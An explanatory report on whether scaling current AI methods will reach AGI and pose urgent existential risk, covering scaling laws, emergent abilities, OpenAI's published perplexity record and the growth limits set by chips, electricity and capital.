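# Will scaling current AI methods produce dangerous systems, and how urgent is the risk?

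## What the two sides disagree about

Scaling an artificial intelligence (AI) system means improving it by using a larger network, more training data and more computation. Leading AI companies have relied heavily on scaling since about 2020, and that work led to the large language models (LLMs) behind products such as ChatGPT. Some researchers, called scale maximalists, think scaling is enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, without a fundamental new idea. Scaling sceptics think current methods will fall short of AGI however far companies scale them.

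People also disagree, separately, about what would happen if scaling succeeds. Some fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and some of them expect the danger within years. Others think this fear is misplaced, or that the danger is distant enough to manage as it arises. Public debate often treats the two disputes as one, although resolving one would settle little about the other.

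### How developers train a model

An LLM is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, which set the strength of the connections between the network's units. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes it as a loop. The parameters start out random. The model predicts the next item in a sequence, a "loss function" measures how wrong the prediction was, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. For a large model, this loop repeats over trillions of tokens. Nobody needs to label the data, because the text already contains the right answer. After "the cat jumped on the", for example, the target is whatever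 word comes next in the text. Developers judge the result on text they held back from training.

The cost of pretraining follows a rule of thumb. Compute, the amount of calculation, comes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens,

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts a token, which makes 2 FLOP, and working out the adjustment takes about 4 more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs around 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and doubling both quantities quadruples the bill. (Many recent models use only part of the network for each token. For these, N counts the active part.)

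After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and solve tasks, increasingly by reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and reward. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the usual procedure in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The model receives a problem and takes perhaps thousands of steps of reasoning or action before it offers a solution. A grader scores the solution, and the score becomes the training signal for every step that led to it. Sutskever pointed out that in this simple form the model learns nothing until it has finished. RL works best in mathematics and programming, where, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* explains, a checker can verify answers.

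Inference means running a trained model. The model's parameters no longer change, but the operator can still choose how much compute to spend on each answer, for example by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and taking the most common one. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) report that taking the most common answer raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a mathematics test. The gain levelled off before 100 answers per question.

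### Three meanings of "scaling current methods"

The phrase "scaling current methods" has at least three meanings. The narrowest is larger pretraining alone, with more parameters and more text. A wider meaning covers every known input, including more spending on RL and inference. The widest also includes routine algorithmic improvement, meaning the better data, cheaper training and small design changes that engineers steadily produce anyway.

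OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, shows how much depends on the choice. It was the first of OpenAI's "reasoning models", which learn through RL to write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) compares it with GPT-4o, an earlier model, on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's score rose to 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and to 93% when a scoring function selected the answer from 1,000 attempts. Accuracy rose smoothly with both more RL and more time to think, but OpenAI said the limits on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those of pretraining.

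If scaling means only larger pretraining, then o1 counts as a new method. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, took that side when it tested o1's successor, o3. Scores on the puzzles had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. A preview of o3 then reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times the compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) concluded, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained the preview on part of the benchmark's public practice set and later released a different o3. ARC Prize also admitted that its account of how o3 works was speculation, but its central observation, that years of larger pretraining had barely raised the score, does not depend on that account.

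Those who count every input see the same events as more scaling. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that RL followed the "more compute = better performance" trend of pretraining, and that o3 used ten times more training compute and inference-time reasoning. *o1*, a technical primer on the Alignment Forum, puts the model "solidly within the existing LLM paradigm" because it starts from a pretrained base. *Scaling Laws*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, compares the dispute to one about computer chips. Anyone who measured progress by clock speed alone would have seen it stop in the 2000s, although manufacturers had moved on to putting several cores on a chip. For Irpan (2024), too, the sensible response to a compute bottleneck is to look for new ways to use compute, and o1 provided one.

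Sutskever is less sure that the word "scaling" still applies. He told Patel "I wouldn't even call it scaling" when discussing the turn to RL, and he thought the line between scaling and merely using one's resources had become "a little bit ambiguous".

Part of the dispute is therefore about wording. Both sides accept that pretraining alone did not produce o1's results and that RL, once developers had it working, improved with compute, but they disagree about whether to call this scaling. The wider definitions of scaling also cover more methods over time, because the set of "known inputs" grows. RL on long chains of thought was not an established use of compute in 2022 but was by 2025. A scale-maximalist can therefore count each new method as scaling once it works and never be proved wrong. A sceptic can also avoid being proved wrong by counting every improvement as a new idea.

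Apart from the dispute over words, there is still the factual question of how many more advances as large as o1 AGI requires and how hard they will be to find. The leaders of the field give different answers. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a collection of such remarks, quotes Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, as saying "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed". In the same collection, OpenAI's Sam Altman says that, going by what we see today, it will happen.

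### Where the label came from

The label has been ambiguous from the start. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could do hundreds of things, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry. A writer at the technology site The Next Web argued that it brought AGI no closer. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, replied on Twitter on 14 May, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

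The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reprints his whole thread, and the rest of it is milder than the slogan. De Freitas wanted models that were bigger, but also safer, more efficient and faster, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". He wrote that research on these problems "is needed" and named one line of work on memory as an example. He dismissed "philosophy about symbols", the idea that networks need built-in rules for handling symbols explicitly. His list fits the widest of the three meanings, and arguably goes beyond it. News reports left out this detail. The Independent's *'The Game is Over'* reported him as saying that Gato just needed scaling up.

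The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied at once in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He called the hypothesis "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but conceded that the name was "not entirely fair", since de Freitas knew that size alone would not be enough. A different name, "scaling maximalism", stuck. It was in print by August 2022 in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers who work on language processing. In a later post, Marcus wrote that the hypothesis was "now generally called" by that name, and defined it as the view that AGI might arise from larger scale without fundamental new innovation.

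That definition leaves room for routine improvement. Marcus's target is narrower in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), which says that "pure scaling" has failed to produce AGI. The success of o1 does not contradict that claim and may even support it. The same shift in what "scaling" means explains why two news outlets could describe the state of opinion in 2026 in nearly opposite terms. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) calls it "more or less consensus" that scaling LLMs will not lead to AGI. That is the reporter's own estimate, and the scaling he mocks is building ever bigger clusters of chips. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, but it uses the word for the whole package of pretraining, feedback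 and RL.

### The argument from scaling to urgent risk

People who go from scaling to alarm seldom write out every step. In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. More inputs predictably improve models.
2. The inputs can keep growing: developers will find the chips, electricity, data and money for further rounds.
3. The gains reach general ability and real work, and do not stop at test scores.
4. AI then speeds up its own development, since capable systems can do AI research.
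5. Such systems would be dangerous. People might lose the power to correct or stop them, or might use them to do enormous harm.
6. So action is urgent, because the danger could arrive before anyone has prepared for it.

The first three steps together make up the claim that scaling is enough, but they can fail separately. The method may work and still run out of data, and Sutskever told Patel that the data for pretraining is "very clearly finite". The argument also depends more than it seems to on the move from step 1 to step 3. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that prediction error falls with compute along a regular curve, from a strong one, that new abilities appear as the error falls. Experiments can refute the weak version, but the argument needs something like the strong one. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think no test can refute the strong version, because its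 defenders do not state in advance which abilities will appear or when.

Step 4 mostly concerns speed. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel's debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic, it follows directly from success at scaling. If LLMs keep improving, there is reason to expect systems by 2040, or much sooner, that automate most cognitive labour and so accelerate AI progress. If they do not, Patel thinks AGI will take much longer. Someone who rejects step 4 can still accept that dangerous systems are coming, but would expect more time to deal with them. Step 5 does not mention scaling. Step 6 is partly a judgement about what precautions cost and how long they take, so two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about it.

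The argument does not require scaling in the narrow sense of bigger pretraining. A dangerous system would be just as dangerous if it came from RL, so showing that bigger pretraining has stalled would not refute the argument. But the regular curves that justify the word "predictably" in step 1 come mainly from pretraining, and each added method makes the forecast less precise.

### Two independent questions

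"Is scaling enough?" and "would the result be dangerous?" allow four combinations of answers, and prominent people have held each of them.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, clearly answers yes to both questions. In *AGI, ASI, A*I* he remarks that anyone who eyeballs the rate of improvement would expect to "get there by 2026 or 2027". He was the first author of a 2016 paper on accidents in AI systems, which Michael and colleagues list among the works that explain why researchers fear a catastrophe.

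Sutskever doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and expects progress to come from research into new methods, "just with big computers". Yet *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) recounts that he left OpenAI to found a company called Safe Superintelligence. According to *Ilya Sutskever*, an online summary of the same conversation, he thinks "the whole problem" is the power that such systems would have.

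Transformer quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." In an October 2024 interview with the Wall Street Journal, he also dismissed the idea of AI as an existential threat.

Fewer well-known people defend the remaining combination, that scaling is enough but not dangerous. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, comes close to this view. In October 2023 he and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine Noema that LLMs had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. In July of that year, he and three co-authors had called AI's existential risk an illusion in the same magazine, though they took its more ordinary harms seriously.

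| | The result would threaten humanity | The result would not threaten humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Scaling is enough** | Dario Amodei: the current rate of progress points to AGI by 2026 or 2027; early work on how AI could go wrong | Blaise Agüera y Arcas: LLMs already have the main parts of AGI; existential risk is an illusion |
| **Scaling is not enough** | Ilya Sutskever: 100 times more scale would not transform everything; the power of later systems is the problem | Yann LeCun: LLMs will not reach human level by scaling; the existential threat is not real |

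Ordinary researchers also separate the question of whether scaling will be enough from the question of whether AI is dangerous. Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 active authors in language processing in May and June 2022. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in their field, although the respondents had guessed that 47% would. But 36% found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Even if that 36% included everyone who agreed with the claim about scaling, more than half of it did not agree with that claim. The respondents were about 5% of those eligible and leaned towards American academics, and the survey predates ChatGPT, so the percentages are weak evidence of opinion in 2026.

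## What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

The argument that scaling creates urgent risk starts with the claim that more inputs predictably improve models. The best support for this claim comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs and then use to forecast how badly a model from a larger run will predict the next token. The formulas don't forecast what that model will be able to do, and most of the serious disagreement is about how a model's abilities relate to its prediction error.

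The usual measure of error is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the loss for that token, and the average over a whole test text is the loss of the model. Lower is better. A loss of 0.69 means that the right token typically got a probability of 50%, and a loss of 1.94 means that it typically got about 14%. ("Typically" here refers to the geometric mean.)

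### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

The formulas that encouraged companies to scale came from OpenAI. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along power laws, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, the law was

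L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where L is the loss and N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, which is a cut of 5%. The exponent for data was 0.095, so doubling the data cuts the loss by about 6%.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers with a fixed compute budget to build a very large model, train it on a fairly modest amount of text and stop early. Developers followed this advice for two years. GPT-3, for example, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

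The advice turned out to be wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and data should grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and that most large models of the time had been trained on far too little text. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's Gopher, which was four times as large and took about the same compute to train. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier mistake to Kaplan's team extrapolating from the early part of training runs, before the models had finished learning.

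Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

As before, N counts parameters and D counts training tokens. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the three terms. E is the loss of an ideal model, which would be above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the loss added by using a network of limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a limited sample of text. The constants A and B set how large these added losses are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

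### A worked example

For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083, and the data penalty is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.163. Their sum, about 0.25, is the reducible loss, the part that more scale can remove. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted total loss of 1.94.

Multiplying both inputs by ten gives a model with 700 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes 100 times the compute, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, up from 6 × 10²³. The size penalty falls to 0.038 and the data penalty to 0.086, so the reducible loss is about 0.12, half of what it was, and the total loss is 1.81. The hundredfold increase in compute has lowered the total loss by about 6% and raised the typical probability of the right token from about 14% to about 16%.

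Another hundredfold increase in compute would halve the reducible loss again, to about 0.06, and a third would bring it to about 0.03. Each step takes 100 times as much compute as the last and removes half as much loss, because halving a penalty of the form A/N^a always requires multiplying N by the same factor, 2^(1/a). With the 2022 exponents, that factor is about 8 for parameters and about 12 for data.

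### How firm the constants are

The constants in the 2022 formula are less certain than reported. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data behind the formula from a published graph, fitted it again, and got substantially different constants. They found that the original constants fit the reconstructed data poorly, and judged the original margins of error implausibly narrow.

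The revision resolved an inconsistency in the 2022 paper. The paper's formula recommended 40 billion parameters for Chinchilla's compute budget, but DeepMind had built the model with 70 billion, based on its other two methods. At the best split of a compute budget, a × A/N^a has to equal b × B/D^b, since otherwise a developer could lower the loss by moving compute between parameters and data. With the 2022 constants, the two sides are 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla, which implies that DeepMind should have built a smaller model and used more text. With the revised constants, both sides are about 0.028, so the formula now agrees with the rest of the paper.

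*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results on C4, another collection of web text, assuming that the two exponents are equal. Its figures are close to the replication's. The last two columns below repeat the worked example with each set of constants.

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b | Reducible loss, Chinchilla | Reducible loss, ten times both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
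| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.35 | 2,085 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 521 | 0.35 | 1,488 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The practical rule still holds despite these revisions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best number of tokens per parameter changes with compute as C^((a−b)/(a+b)). When a and b are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero, so the ratio barely changes. The estimate of how much improvement remains is much less certain. The original fit put Chinchilla's loss 0.25 above the floor, but the revised constants put it only 0.16 above.

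Forecasting loss is also harder than fitting a formula to existing results. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reanalysed the same 2022 data. The formula fitted the full dataset well. But when the researchers fitted it only to the runs that used less compute, and used it to forecast runs with up to 50 times as much, its forecasts were poor and the errors grew with the gap in compute. OpenAI had more success with its own models. According to its technical report of March 2023, it predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. One difference is that OpenAI was extrapolating a single training recipe, while the 2022 formula has to cover every combination of model size and amount of data. Forecasting loss well is probably possible for a developer with a stable recipe, but not for an outsider relying on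 a published formula.

### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that it is odd for these curves to have inspired a spending boom, because although they are impressively regular, they show poor returns from scaling. He calls this the "scaling paradox", because the models nevertheless improved very quickly. In the 2020 work, the exponent for compute was about 0.05, so halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

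The compute needed to halve the loss depends on whether one means the total loss or only the reducible part, which is the part above the floor. The 2020 law has no floor, so the loss can in theory keep falling towards zero. The 2022 formula has a floor of 1.69, so no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94, but a developer could halve the reducible part with about 100 times the compute. Returns therefore look much worse when measured by total loss than by reducible loss, and the data cannot fully settle which measure is right, because every estimate of the floor is an extrapolation.

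The usual reply to Ord is that small falls in loss have brought large gains in ability. One reason might be that loss is an average per token, and differences per token compound. In the worked example the loss falls by 0.12, so over a passage of 100 tokens the larger model gives the actual text about 200,000 times the probability that the smaller one does. Another might be that learning a rare but valuable skill barely changes the average. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model learns arithmetic and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0, its average loss falls by only 0.0005.

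The reply shows that the benefit of a step may be much larger than the fall in loss suggests, but the next step still takes 100 times as much compute. Whether anyone can keep scaling up depends on chips, data and money, which the reply doesn't address. The reply also weakens step 1 of the argument. If a trivial change in the loss can include a whole new skill, then a precise forecast of the loss is little help in predicting which skills will arrive.

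### From loss to abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether new abilities arrive suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They plotted scores on dozens of tasks against training compute for several families of models. On three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero across several sizes, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Scores on other tasks followed the same pattern, with the jump at different sizes. This was a concern for safety because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

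In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues attributed apparent sudden jumps in ability to the way tests are scored. Suppose a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce the whole answer about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time, so steady improvement per token can look like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, most of the jump disappeared. With more test questions, they also found that smaller models did better than chance where earlier scores had shown no ability. In a large collection of tasks called BIG-bench, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, both of them all-or-nothing.

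This explains many of the jumps, but they are less harmless than the word "mirage" implies. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a user who needs the right total can't use one that is nearly right. When only a fully correct result is useful, the useful ability does arrive suddenly, even if an underlying measure was improving smoothly. The work by Schaeffer and colleagues suggests that smooth measures could give warning of a jump, provided that someone is tracking the right one beforehand. That may not always work either. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even under smooth measures.

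Attempts to forecast task scores directly have had mixed results. OpenAI reported that it had successfully forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The same report said that some abilities were still hard to predict, and gave the example of a task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), reviewed the published attempts and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up, such as a different validation dataset, could alter the trend entirely. Later that year, however, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple found that a simple power law described accuracy on several standard tests well when they held the number of tokens per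 parameter fixed.

These results are compatible. Forecasts tend to work for a known test when the models share a training recipe and the smaller ones already score above chance. They do not work for an ability that nobody has thought to test, which is the case that matters most for the argument about danger. The evidence fits Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's distinction between a weak scaling hypothesis, about error, and a strong one, about new abilities. The weak hypothesis is supported by successful predictions, while the strong one is supported mostly by explanations after the fact.

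### OpenAI's perplexity series

For several years outsiders could not check whether the loss of the largest models was still falling, because the leading companies kept the figures secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly to propose that companies agree on common limits based on loss.

The plot shows the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, from GPT-3.5 onwards. The test text is OpenAI's internal codebase, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. The figures are lower than those in the worked example, but the two aren't comparable because the text and the tokens differ.

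| Level of log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | "groundbreaking results" on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 50 to 51% | further abilities, which he does not claim to know |

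The probabilities in the middle column follow from the definition of the loss. They change only slightly, and in that respect the series is the best illustration so far of the reply to Ord.

The line did not fall evenly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees little difference on the plot between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for the larger GPT-4.5. The line then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 through GPT-6.2 to an unreleased model. Pachocki attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

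The flat stretch may be consistent with the scaling laws, which predict a fall in loss only when the inputs to pretraining grow. During those years OpenAI put much of its effort into the later stages of training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that even GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on further training of a smaller model. But the flat stretch counts against Pachocki's larger claim that this one number "largely" describes what models can do. OpenAI's models became far more capable between 2023 and late 2025 with little change in it, mainly through reasoning. Pachocki himself concedes that step-by-step reasoning "does not reduce perplexity", although it greatly increases ability.

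GPT-4.5 had a perplexity similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that people widely saw GPT-4.5 as disappointing and took it as a sign that scaling had reached its limit. A lower loss seems to give a model potential that later training still has to bring out.

Pachocki also notes that companies use different test texts and training data, which makes their figures hard to compare, and that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity possible on this text. He expects progress in perplexity to slow as models approach that limit, while each smaller gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. He gives no evidence that smaller gains will bring larger leaps, and that claim would let either a fast or a slow fall in perplexity count as rapid progress.

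The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the plot may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer generally packs more text into each token, which raises the loss per token, so an uncorrected plot would make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since the held-out sample is small. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on the same test text with the same tokenizer and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test at least gives usable results on another company's model.

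For testing scaling laws, the plot's main limitation is that it shows loss by date rather than by training compute. Raschka takes it as confirmation that pretraining has not hit a plateau, but says he would still love to see it plotted against compute. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better data or algorithms. The plot is good evidence that pretraining was still improving in 2026, but it cannot show whether the loss stayed on the curve a scaling law would have predicted.

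### Laws of nature or observed regularities

Marcus thinks the word "law" misleads people. According to R&D World, he said of scaling laws in an October 2025 talk at the Royal Society, "They're empirical observations, like Moore's Law. And Moore's Law ran out." (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) As evidence, he said that Meta's Llama 4 "fell off the curve" and that GPT-5, after years of promises, was "just okay".

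Scaling laws are observed regularities without an agreed explanation, so they don't show where the trend will end. Researchers have proposed theories, but *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still says that the reason why loss follows a power law "remains unclear". The best-known constants needed revision within two years, and the 2020 version led the field to train models on too little data for their size. A pure power law also cannot hold forever, because it predicts that loss will keep falling towards zero, while the unpredictability of text sets a minimum above zero.

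His examples are much weaker. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, so it doesn't show what happens when compute increases. "Just okay" is also a judgment of a product, while scaling laws predict loss. Llama 4 may have been poorly trained, and because scaling laws describe well-run training, a bad run will have higher loss than the law predicts. But attributing every disappointing model to bad training would make the law impossible to refute. Companies could test it by publishing loss against compute for a series of models with similar recipes, but those able to do so mostly have not. OpenAI has released such a series since his talk, and it is evidence against the idea that improvement in pretraining had already faded.

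Like scaling laws, Moore's law had no deep theory behind it, yet it held well enough for about half a century to change most of the world's economy before it slowed. But Moore's law described progress over time, so it ended when progress slowed. A scaling law relates a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it, so it could remain accurate even if progress stopped because no one could supply 100 times more of both.

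## Whether compute, data and money can keep growing

Since 2020, developers have increased training compute about a hundredfold every three years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. The largest training run it has recorded, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The argument for urgent risk depends on this growth continuing for some years, or on something else taking its place.

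### The cost of four more years

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, the cost of the largest training run grows about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4). If the largest run costs $1 billion now, the largest run would cost $3.6 billion after one year, $13 billion after two, $46 billion after three and about $160 billion after four.

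The table shows how far the result depends on the two rates.

| Growth of training compute per year | Growth of compute per dollar per year | Growth of cost per year | Cost after four years, starting from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.4 times | 3.6 times | $163 billion |
| 6 times | 1.4 times | 4.3 times | $337 billion |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.9 times | $67 billion |
| 5 times | 1.3 times | 3.8 times | $219 billion |
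| 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | $10 billion |

The growth of compute matters most. The lower figure for compute per dollar comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which finds that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Shortages can temporarily cancel that gain, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. The example also leaves out experiments and failed attempts. Final training runs account for only a minority of developers' spending on research compute, according to a March 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

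The largest companies could conceivably pay $160 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 at close to $40 billion, about a quarter of that amount. But a fifth year of growth at the same rate would bring the cost to $580 billion, and a sixth to about $2 trillion.

### Chips and electricity

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with as much total computing power as about 20 million units of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

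The leading laboratories have grown faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together still used only 15 to 20% of the operational total at the end of 2025, so their share can still grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% after five. At those rates, by about 2030 the leading companies could no longer grow faster than the chip supply, and they would reach that limit sooner if four or five companies were competing for the same chips.

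Some shortages are already visible. Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late.

Electricity is a tighter constraint in some places than in others. The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026, about twice what New York City uses (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that all data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024. The 2030 figure is an average draw of about 108 GW, a little under 3% of the world's electricity.

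A single training run is harder to supply, because it needs a lot of power in one place or a few linked places. The largest data centre that Epoch AI lists, built by Amazon for Anthropic in Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 GW. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. An earlier Epoch AI paper, from April 2025, projected that the leading supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW, contain 2 million chips and cost $200 billion. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, the paper concluded that companies would probably find the chips and the money, but might not find the power.

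Construction has kept pace so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or more than threefold a year. In 2024, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined limits from power, chip production, data and the delays within a training run that limit its speed. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grows fourfold a year from 2025, it would reach that level around the end of 2029.

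### Capital

Training runs that are technically feasible still need funding. Fitzgerald calculates from company guidance that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. They spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google, Meta and Amazon spent more cash than they took in. After announcing these results, the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day. Google's parent company and Meta now plan to raise $85 billion and $95 billion from investors, respectively.

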